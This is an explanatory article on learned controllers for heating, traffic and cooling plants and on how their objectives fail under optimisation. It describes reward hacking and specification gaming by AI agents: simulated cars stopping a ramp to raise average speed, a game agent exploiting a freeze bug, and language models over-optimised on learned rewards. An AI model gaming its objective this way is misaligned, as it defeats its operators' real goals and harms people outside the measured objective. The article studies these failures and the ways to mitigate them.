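# Where learned optimisation works in the real world, and where its objectives get gamed

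## How a learned controller is given its objective

A controller is a device or program that adjusts a machine to keep some quantity near a wanted value. A household thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a setpoint, the temperature the occupant has chosen, and turns the heating up or down. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote the controller's rule by hand. In learned optimisation, they fit the rule, or a model it depends on, to data, and the controller then chooses actions that raise a numerical objective.

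Learned controllers now manage cooling plants, highway speed limits, traffic lights and delivery fleets, and engineers are trying them on power grids. Some have saved energy or time. Others have raised their score while serving its purpose less well or making things worse for other people. Much of the difference depends on how easily people in a given domain can state what the controller should optimise. Most of the difficulties appear even in a simple thermostat.

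### From a thermostat to a reward

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran two learned thermostat controllers for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. An electric heat pump warmed the house, with less efficient resistance heating as a backup.

The state is the situation at a given moment. In that house, it consisted of the indoor temperature and forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine. The action is whatever the controller can change, in this case the setpoint, which each controller could reset once an hour in half-degree steps. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from what the controller observes. The reward is the number that a learning controller tries to maximise over time. Mulayim and colleagues built theirs from prices, so that a high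 reward meant a low bill. They charged 15 cents for each kilowatt-hour of electricity and 80 cents for each kilowatt of the highest power draw in the coming day. They also penalised discomfort, by the degree and by the hour, whenever the room missed the occupants' preferred temperature (18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m., 20 °C otherwise).

Heating has delayed effects. Power spent at 5 a.m. pays off at 7, so a controller that looked only at the next reward would never warm the house in advance. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, a weighted sum of all later rewards:

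Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future rewards count. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling controller that acts every five minutes with γ = 0.98. A reward just under three hours away therefore counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward eight hours away counts about 14% as much. The objective thus gives little weight to any evening benefit from cooling a room in the morning.

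The Indiana controllers instead planned over a fixed horizon of 24 hours. Utilities usually base demand charges on the highest draw in a whole month, which a one-day plan cannot cover, so the researchers scaled down the monthly price as an approximation.

### Reinforcement learning and predictive control

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Many algorithms do so by estimating Q(x, u), the return to expect after taking action u in state x. In the variant known as Q-learning, each new experience corrects the estimate a little:

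Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u) ]

The bracket holds the difference between the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action u′ in the next state x′) and the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is added to the old estimate. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q.

Model-predictive control uses a model of the house to predict how the temperature would change under different heating plans. At each step, the controller finds the plan with the lowest cost over the planning horizon and carries out only its first action. An hour later, it measures the temperature and plans again. When engineers fit the model to data, this is also learned optimisation.

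Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that predictive control can include limits directly in the optimisation problem, whereas it is difficult to guarantee them with reinforcement learning. If the cost function changes, engineers may also have to retrain a reinforcement-learning policy on new data, while a predictive controller can use the new function at the next step. However, a trained policy needs very little computation to run and does not need a model simple enough to optimise over.

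Reinforcement learning and predictive control overlap in practice. The reinforcement-learning controller in Indiana solved a predictive-control problem every hour. It counted as reinforcement learning because it kept adjusting its model of the house and its internal cost weights from experience, whereas the controller it was compared with used a model that the researchers fitted once and did not update.

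### Where the learning takes place

A controller can learn on the live system, from logged data or in a simulator. The great advantage of live learning is that the controller learns from the real house, but it also exposes the residents to actions whose effects nobody knows yet.

Training on logged data avoids that risk at the start. Mulayim and colleagues first trained their reinforcement-learning controller to imitate the existing thermostat, using a month of records, and then let it update itself daily in operation. Even so, the house grew cold at first, and an occupant complained on the second day. Training on logs can also confuse correlation with cause. Ali and colleagues built a simulated hotel from the real hotel's records. The old controls had opened the cooling valves when rooms were hot, so for some rooms the simulator linked open valves with heat instead of cooling. The team dropped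 the simulator and now trains its reinforcement-learning agent on recorded sequences of states and actions. The agent still runs in shadow mode, meaning that the software logs its recommendations without carrying them out, so nobody has yet measured its effect on comfort or energy use in a real building.

Most researchers train in simulators, where mistakes do no harm. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, cites an earlier survey by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies it covered had reached a real building. Moving a controller from a simulator to a building can work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes one that was trained in a digital model and then installed in a home in Madrid without further tuning. It kept the rooms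 mostly comfortable over a few weeks of spring. The model's main flaw was that it could not accurately reproduce the warming effect of sunshine. The controller in Indiana also had trouble with sunshine, and its estimate of solar heating drifted below zero, as if the sun cooled the house. A good result in simulation is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from live operation, even when the simulator is based on measurements.

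### Forecasts with rules attached

Many systems that companies advertise as AI use a model to make a forecast from data, and a rule written by people, rather than a learned policy, to turn the forecast into an action. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) calls this "human-driven RL", because people and models together do what a reinforcement-learning agent would do alone.

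When a system applies a decision rule to forecasts, the rule contains the objective. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that two navigation services could use identical traffic forecasts and still send drivers along different roads if one optimises for arrival time and the other for fuel. A vendor's description may not make clear whether a product works this way. Ali and colleagues' hotel system, for example, has both a forecaster and a learning agent. They warn that the phrase "forecast-driven control" is ambiguous, because the forecasts do not feed into the agent's decisions in the current version.

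### What the objective counts, and what it leaves out

Comfort cannot be measured directly, so the Indiana controllers used a proxy, a measurable quantity that an optimiser pursues in place of what people actually want. Their proxy was the air temperature in the return duct, together with a schedule of preferred temperatures. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that proxies are often unavoidable, because the true goal either gives feedback too rarely to learn from or is too hard to specify. Comfort is a goal of the second kind. In two of the three complaints during the reinforcement-learning month, someone was cold even though the house was at 18 °C, exactly the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour.

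The choice of proxy also affects how results are judged. Mulayim and colleagues compared learned controllers with an ordinary thermostat at the occupants' own settings. After adjusting for outdoor temperature, they estimated energy savings of 20.9% for reinforcement learning and 18.1% for predictive control. But the learned controllers had also kept the house cooler, at averages of 18.3 °C for reinforcement learning and 19.1 °C for predictive control, against 19.9 °C for the thermostat. When the researchers adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the credit for colder rooms, the savings fell to 8.0% and 11.3%. This put predictive control ahead, although the gap between the two methods was not statistically significant under either adjustment, and the data came from different winters. Both sets of figures are correct, but only the second measures whether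 the equipment ran more efficiently.

A constraint is a limit that the controller must respect however much reward a breach would bring, whereas a penalty only reduces the reward. The reinforcement-learning reward in Indiana subtracted three dollars for each degree-hour of discomfort, so one degree of chill for one hour counted as much as 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity, more than a fifth of what the house used on a cold day. Even with this penalty, the house ran one to two degrees below the preferred temperature on a cold day. One likely reason is that the controller planned with a simpler internal objective, whose weight on temperature started near zero and had to adapt. A minimum temperature imposed as a constraint would not have depended on getting such weights right. In the hotel design, Ali and colleagues impose a constraint through a safety guard, a fixed rule that overrides the learned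 policy. It stops any valve from moving more than ten percentage points in a five-minute cycle, and training cannot alter it.

The measurement boundary separates the effects that an objective includes from those it leaves out. The Indiana objective included electricity use at the house and temperature in the duct, but not effects on the power station or the neighbours, or wear on the heat pump. Every objective has such a boundary, and a narrow one is harmless as long as few important effects fall outside it.

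### Three failures that people run together

When a learned controller does harm, commentators tend to say that it gamed its objective, and sometimes they are right. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Similarly, if a cooling controller's reward includes a bonus for using little energy, the controller scores well by keeping a valve closed while the room overheats. Ali and colleagues therefore give no bonus for consumption below the target.

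Researchers also call this reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues trace it either to a flawed reward or to an environment with too few restrictions. Engineers correct a flawed reward by revising it, and an underrestricted environment by fixing the bug and adding the missing constraint. A weak optimiser may never find the loophole, so Krakovna and colleagues infer that correct specification becomes more important as algorithms improve.

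Strategic response is a change in behaviour by people or firms because a system measures, pays or steers them. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports field experiments on smart thermostats in which users' behaviour eroded the savings that engineering models had predicted. Users frequently overrode the programmed schedules, and some estimates suggest that consumption rose, by 2.3% for electricity and 4.2% for gas, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Some of this behaviour is barely strategic. Saed Alizamir of UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, found that people who press "hold" to override the programme tend to use more energy because they forget to release it. A power company that adjusts its bids to a market rule is a clearer example of strategic response, but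 in both cases the forecast fails because engineers treated people's behaviour as fixed.

Displaced harm is harm that shifts outside what a system measures, whether or not anyone gamed the system. Smart thermostats commonly let a house cool overnight and reheat it before the occupants get up. Each household saves energy, but the houses reheat at about the same time. A Cornell University study of thermostat data found a daily morning peak in heating demand 40% higher on average, which earlier estimates had missed, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. Max Zhang, who co-wrote the study, said that this was not yet a problem because few homes had heat pumps, but would become one as more heating turned electric. Random delays can break up exact synchronisation on a small local network, but they do little about a broad morning peak that arrives before solar panels produce much power.

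Confusing the three leads to the wrong fix. A better reward would keep the hotel's valve open but would not stop a tenant from pressing "hold". Even a perfect reward for each household would not reduce the morning peak, since every thermostat in the Cornell data may already have worked well for its owner.

### Five questions to ask of a domain

These distinctions suggest five questions about any place where somebody proposes to install a learned controller. The thermostat gives mixed answers.

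1. Can anyone measure the thing wanted directly? Electricity, yes. Comfort shows up only through temperature and the occasional complaint.

2. Can engineers write down what is forbidden as constraints? A minimum temperature and a maximum valve speed are easy to state. Enforcing them during learning is harder. Reiter and colleagues report that safe reinforcement-learning policies still tend either to be too cautious or to risk breaking their limits.

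3. Do the effects stay inside the measurement boundary? For one house they nearly do. For a million houses on the same schedule they do not, so the answer can change with scale while the controller stays the same.

4. Do those affected respond strategically? Water in a pipe does not care how an engineer scores it. Occupants override, and firms with money at stake can be expected to go further.

5. Do bad outcomes show soon enough, and mildly enough, to learn from? A chilly bedroom produces a complaint by the next day and no lasting damage. A burst pipe in a once-a-decade freeze is another matter. Reiter and colleagues single out large but rare losses as particularly difficult for reinforcement learning, because the data contain so few of them, and no owner would let a controller burst the pipes a few times for practice.

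## How a proxy and its purpose come apart under optimisation

Most proxies are sensible when people first choose them. On an ordinary road, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so a traffic engineer who wants shorter journeys can reasonably measure speed. But a controller rewarded for speed may raise it in ways that make some journeys much longer.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training reinforcement-learning agents in four simulators on nine deliberately flawed rewards. They then scored each agent on the true reward, the objective they actually wanted. Researchers can write down the true reward in a simulator, but not in most real systems. Later researchers tested remedies on the same traffic task, also in simulation, so we can't infer from these results how often such failures happen on real roads.

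### The car that never merges

In one experiment, cars on a ramp try to join a highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving: they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The learned policy sets the acceleration of the self-driving cars. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them.

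Pan and colleagues trained neural networks to control self-driving cars. They wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to brake. This raised the average speed but made the average commute longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

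Some round numbers, chosen for illustration, show how this can happen. Suppose that 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 20 drive at 27 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second and it stands still. The mean speeds are:

- merging: 27 m/s
- blocking: (19 × 30 + 0) / 20 = 28.5 m/s

A controller rewarded for mean speed will therefore block the ramp. Now suppose that each car has 3 kilometres to travel, and that the blocked car is still waiting when the count stops after 1,200 seconds. The mean travel times are:

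- merging: 3,000 / 27 ≈ 111 seconds
- blocking: (19 × 100 + 1,200) / 20 = 155 seconds

Blocking gives a higher reward only when there are enough highway cars. With n highway cars and one ramp car, the mean speed under blocking is 30n / (n + 1), which exceeds 27 only when n is greater than nine. An engineer who tested the controller with eight highway cars would see it merge properly and might conclude that the reward was sound. In heavier traffic, the controller would get a higher reward by leaving the car on the ramp.

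The two measures give different results when a car is stationary. Its speed cannot fall below zero, which limits how much it can lower the average speed, but its travel time grows for as long as it waits. If the highway cars kept to 30 metres per second, a short wait could even give a lower mean travel time than immediate merging, provided the ramp car's whole journey took less than about 322 seconds.

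### Nine wrong rewards

Pan and colleagues sorted their nine rewards into three types of error. In misweighting, the reward includes the right things but weights them wrongly. A designer might want short commutes and, to limit carbon emissions, gentle acceleration, but put too little weight on acceleration. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as speed in place of commute time. In a scope error, the reward covers too small an area or too short a period. A city that monitored speeds only on its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

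The table lists all nine. The last two columns concern what happened to the true reward as the researchers trained larger networks.

| Simulator | Type of error | What was wrong with the training reward | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
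| Traffic | Ontological | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Misweighting | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Video game | Ontological | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
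| Blood glucose | Ontological | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. The researchers designed the errors themselves, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail.

Some of the five are also less clearly failures than others. In the epidemic simulator, the policy raised or lowered COVID-19 restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Its reward covered health and the economy but not politics. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many public health officials might welcome that, but Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because people may not accept strict rules when they see few signs of infection.

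The true objective in the blood-glucose case depends even more on whose purpose counts. The agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and its reward measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues considered a patient with little money and made the expected cost of treatment the true objective. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The larger network reduced the health risk, but it used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Later researchers used the same simulator but treated cost as the proxy and health as the true reward.

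The four harmless cases show that a wrong reward need not lead to bad behaviour. In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and then measured the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer, and their scores rose because they collected points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high reward for doing nothing.

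"Harmless" here only means that larger networks did not lower the true reward. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. On the merging road, one author also judged that seven of ten policies trained with a misweighted reward were problematic. The author compared the policies with one another, so this does not show that all seven were bad by a fixed standard.

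### Why better optimisers can do worse

Pan and colleagues varied network size by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. They also tried other ways of making an agent more capable, but each in only one simulator, so the evidence for these is thinner than for network size. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulator left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. Giving the agent better information in the epidemic simulator, through more testing for infections, had a similar but smaller effect.

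The sudden shifts are the most worrying result for anyone who has to approve a controller, because an engineer who watched the smaller networks merge would have seen no gradual decline to extrapolate from. The merging example suggests why the shifts are sudden. A car either joins the highway or stays on the ramp, so once a network is capable enough to find the blocking strategy, its behaviour can change all at once.

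Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could catch the bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's choices of action with those of a smaller, trusted policy. For the speed reward on the merging road, three detectors gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one about 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Different detectors did well on different tasks, which limits their use to an engineer who does not know what kind of failure to expect.

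### Proxies that no optimiser can exploit

It would be reassuring to have a proxy that stayed safe however good the optimiser became. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under one reward while lowering it under the other. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

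J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never make the true return worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

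Even the safe version stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day is worth 1 but earns nothing from the proxy, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the controller can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so every non-constant reward has a direction of increasing return in the space of possible visit frequencies. Unless the proxy and the true reward share that direction, some change of policy raises the proxy's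 return and lowers the true return.

This is a demanding standard, as the authors acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training method would move from one to the other and even if the loss would be tiny. The theorem therefore does not show that optimising an imperfect proxy will usually do harm. Safe proxies can also exist when the choice of policies is restricted, since any finite set of policies has at least one non-trivial pair of rewards that is unhackable.

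Restricting a controller can therefore help. On the merging road, a limit on how long a car may wait would rule out the blocking strategy. But somebody has to think of that limit first, so part of the difficulty moves from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

### When the reward leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examined a more specific error, in which the reward covers only some of the attributes of the world that people value. In their model, resources are limited, so improving one attribute can mean giving up some of another. They identified the conditions under which omitting any attribute can cause arbitrarily large harm.

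As a simplified example, suppose a controller has ten units of a resource to divide between two attributes, a and b. People value the result at ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, and running out of either is disastrous. But the controller is rewarded only for a.

| Units of a | Units of b | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
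| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first, the controller spends unused resources, and people are better off. Once those run out, it can only increase a by taking from b. The last small gains in a harm people more than all the earlier gains helped them, and the value falls without limit as b approaches zero. The value rises through the second row, so an engineer who stopped checking there would have missed the decline.

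The result assumes, as Skalse and colleagues describe it, that each further increase in an attribute is worth less to people and takes more from the other attributes. When attributes don't compete in this way, leaving one out of the reward can be harmless, as with the Riverraid agent, for which staying alive brought in points as a by-product. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that relaxing their assumptions can give good solutions even in the worst case. For a real system, it therefore helps to ask whether the things left out of the reward compete with the things included in it. They do on the merging road, where the highway cars gain speed at the ramp car's expense.

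### Correlation depends on how people drive

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest why competent designers choose proxies that later fail. In their account, designers picture a familiar pattern of behaviour, called the base policy, and choose a measure that works well within it. On the merging road, the base policy is roughly how people drive.

They define a proxy as a reward that is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. If R̃ is the proxy and R is the true reward, the correlation is

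r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃) / σ(R̃) × (R − mean of R) / σ(R) ],

where the averages and the standard deviations σ all come from situations and actions under the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. By this definition, the objective has to start out as a reasonable proxy, and the outcome has to be worse than leaving the base policy in place.

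Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed passes the first test, because higher speeds went with shorter commutes when the self-driving cars behaved like human drivers. Pan and colleagues had measured the correlation using their own learned policies, both early and late in training. It was positive in most of the cases they tested, including some where optimisation did harm, but negative for the speed reward on the merging road. The two measurements differ slightly, since Pan and colleagues compared whole runs and Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments. The contrast still fits the explanation, because human drivers do not normally park on a ramp to keep the highway clear, so data on human driving contain few if any cases in which doing so raises the average speed.

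A high correlation in past data is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise, because the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. Under this definition, a controller that earns slightly more true reward than the base policy has not hacked its reward, even if a much better policy was available.

The same explanation applies to rewards that a model learns from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that language models trained too hard on such a reward eventually produce nonsensical responses.

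### Keeping the controller close to familiar behaviour

If a proxy works under familiar behaviour, one remedy is to discourage the controller from straying too far from it. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty from the proxy return:

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base), with λ = σ(R̃) √(1 − r²).

Here μ describes how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The χ² term measures how much these visits differ between the new policy and the base policy, and it is large when the new policy often reaches situations or takes actions that are rare under the base policy. The weight λ shrinks as the correlation r approaches 1, so a better proxy allows the new policy to differ more from the base policy.

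Developers of language models commonly compare only the actions that two policies choose, not the situations they reach. In driving, this comparison could miss the problem, because a car that brakes slightly harder than a human driver at each moment takes almost normal actions but may end up stopped on the ramp.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that their penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. But to set the penalty exactly, an engineer needs to know r, which depends on the true reward that nobody can write down. The engineer might estimate r from true scores for a sample of situations, if people can supply them.

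### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy. In their Max-Min method, they search for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable of these rewards. A second version, Linear Max-Min, only considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which on the merging road were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars.

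The table gives their results for the traffic task. The true reward combines commute time with acceleration and following distance, and numbers closer to zero are better. The worst-case score uses a different scale, where the base policy scores zero.

| Method | True reward | Proxy reward | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | 1,474 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty | −666 | 1,543 | about −19,600 |
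| Max-Min | −750 | 1,547 | −268 |
| Linear Max-Min | −675 | 1,522 | about −11,900 |

All three methods improved on the base policy's true reward, by between a quarter and a third. The penalty improved it most, but the comparison favours the penalty because Liu and colleagues chose its setting using the true reward, which a real engineer would not have. They chose the setting for Max-Min by its worst-case score.

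Max-Min did much better in the worst case. The worst-case scores leave out situations that the base policy never reached, where the true reward could be arbitrarily low. The policy trained with the penalty spent about 0.04% of its time in such situations, so its score understates its risk, while both versions of Max-Min spent none there. Even so, Max-Min's worst-case score was negative, so the calculation did not guarantee any improvement over the base policy, although Max-Min did improve on it in practice.

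Max-Min was also sensitive to the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, and Max-Min achieved a higher true reward than the base policy at only two of them, 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.5 it scored −1,034, slightly worse than the base policy, and at 0.7 it scored −1,399. The penalty beat the base policy at seven of the nine corresponding settings. An engineer who guessed the correlation wrongly could therefore have made traffic worse by using Max-Min. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, but acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one when the correlation is unknown.

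### Repairing the reward with feedback

Both of those methods leave the faulty proxy in place and limit the damage it can do. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the proxy itself. Their method adds a learned correction to the designer's reward and updates it in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
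2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction to fit the answers, then train again.

For the traffic task, each round used 19 runs from each policy, giving 19 × 19 = 361 comparisons. The method was designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already ranked a pair correctly, and otherwise to favour lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's. On the merging road, this means removing the credit for blocking the ramp. Raising the reward for everything the reference policy did might teach the controller to copy that policy, including its mistakes.

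The repaired reward produced near-optimal traffic policies, and new policies trained on it from different starting points also performed well. The method also repaired, after a single round, a different faulty proxy that the researchers made by removing speed from the true reward. Its advantage was less clear in traffic, however. After two updates, it only matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons without using the designer's proxy. In nine repeated runs, it significantly outperformed every competing method at some stage in the other three simulators, but never in traffic.

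The reference policy did not have to be very good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got similar results with a randomly initialised one, because the method used it as a useful contrast and not as an example to follow. This is an advantage over the penalty, which can hold a controller back if it has to stay near a poor policy. But the original reward had to contain some useful information. In a simple grid world, the method failed to recover good behaviour when it started from a random reward.

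The largest uncertainty is about the feedback. No people took part in the comparisons. The researchers generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors, using the formula

P(run A preferred to run B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is the total true reward of a run. Small differences therefore produced inconsistent answers and large differences produced reliable ones. In the grid world, slightly noisier answers made little difference, but doubling the noise setting reduced performance. Real people might make errors that are not random at all. Someone who watched recordings of the highway but not the ramp would probably prefer the runs in which traffic flowed freely, and would teach the controller to keep the ramp blocked.

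## Data centre and building cooling: a measurable reward and a long list of constraints

The objective looks much easier to measure in cooling than on the merging road, where average speed was a poor substitute for short journeys. Owners of large buildings and data centres want to use less electricity, which a meter measures directly. Companies have run learned controllers on real cooling equipment since at least 2016, and several report savings well above 10%. Most of the difficulty has been in specifying what the controller must not do to save energy.

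### How a chiller plant works

Sunshine, outdoor air, people and machines heat a large building. Fans blow the warm indoor air over coils of cold water, which absorbs the heat, and the chiller plant then cools the water again. Like a refrigerator, a chiller uses a compressor to move heat from the chilled water into a separate loop of condenser water, which pumps send to cooling towers outside. Some of that water evaporates there and carries the heat away. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the compressors and cool the water with the towers alone, which engineers call free cooling.

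Running the tower fans faster uses more electricity but returns colder water, which reduces the chillers' work. The best balance between fan and chiller power changes with the weather, the building's heat load and the number of machines running. Most plants follow hand-written rules, known as the sequence of operations, which handle this trade-off only coarsely. Learned controllers are usually compared against these rules.

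### A controller that searches and filters

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built for such plants with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and chooses 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of machines to run.

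The reward is the negative of the plant's energy use over those five minutes. The designers expressed comfort and equipment safety as constraints, not as terms in the reward. An action constraint limits the settings the controller can choose, so the software can check it before applying them. An observation constraint limits a later sensor reading, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, so the controller has to predict whether an action will break it.

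The controller chooses its settings in four steps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every action constraint.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest reading of each constrained sensor.
3. It discards the combinations that seem likely to break an observation constraint.
4. From the rest, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

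The ten networks share a design but start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree about situations that are rare in their training data. The controller uses the spread of their predictions, σ, as a measure of uncertainty and adds it to their average, μ. If a sensor has an upper limit u, the controller keeps a combination only if μ + σ ≤ u for that sensor. From the remaining combinations, it picks the one with the lowest μ + σ for energy use.

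Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supply water must not exceed 45°F. A combination with a predicted maximum of 44.5°F passes if the spread is 0.3°F, but fails if the spread is 0.8°F. Now suppose two combinations pass, one with a predicted power of 400 kW and a spread of 5 kW, and the other with a predicted power of 395 kW and a spread of 20 kW. The controller picks the first, because 400 + 5 is less than 395 + 20.

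In 5% of cycles, the controller explores by subtracting the spread from the predicted power and picking at random, favouring low results. This makes the 395 kW option more attractive, since it might use much less power than predicted. Exploration also provides varied training data. The software retrains the networks daily, and each day of operation adds about 300 examples.

A fifteen-minute horizon is too short for some decisions. The chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the controller would need to predict whether the others could meet the cooling demand for that long. Luo and colleagues used a hand-written rule for this decision and left the other settings to the learned part of the controller.

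### Two live tests

Luo and colleagues tested the controller for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Because the weather strongly affects energy use, they alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules. They left out the two hours after each handover, when the plant might still be responding to the previous controller. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and heat loads, and weighted the differences by how much time the plant spent in each set of conditions.

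The learned controller cut the chiller plant's energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, so the percentage saving for the whole building was smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the larger saving for the commercial complex and the smaller one for the university. The learned controller met the observation constraints about as often as the rule-based controller did.

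Daily alternation makes this some of the best evidence for learned cooling control. The comparison was also demanding, because engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the buildings for the tests. However, the tests took place between the cool and hot seasons, and the savings were smaller when temperatures and heat loads were high, because the equipment was then running close to its maximum capacity, leaving the controller fewer choices. Annual savings could therefore be lower in a place with a long, hot summer.

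Some of the savings came from shifting load from the chillers to the cooling towers. The rules used a fixed temperature setpoint for the condenser water. The learned controller usually chose a lower one, which made the towers work harder but reduced the plant's total power.

The controller also learned to correct for faulty sensors. One chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45°F. The controller set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but if the main thermometer was the one that had drifted, the same behaviour would have sent out water warmer than the managers allowed.

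### Writing down the constraints

The reward took one line to write, but the constraints came to 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings. The building managers had never written them down in this form. They could easily tell when something was wrong, but found it much harder to list in advance, in mathematical terms, everything that could go wrong. Some limits were a single number, while one temperature limit depended on six other quantities, including live measurements and values that a manager might change.

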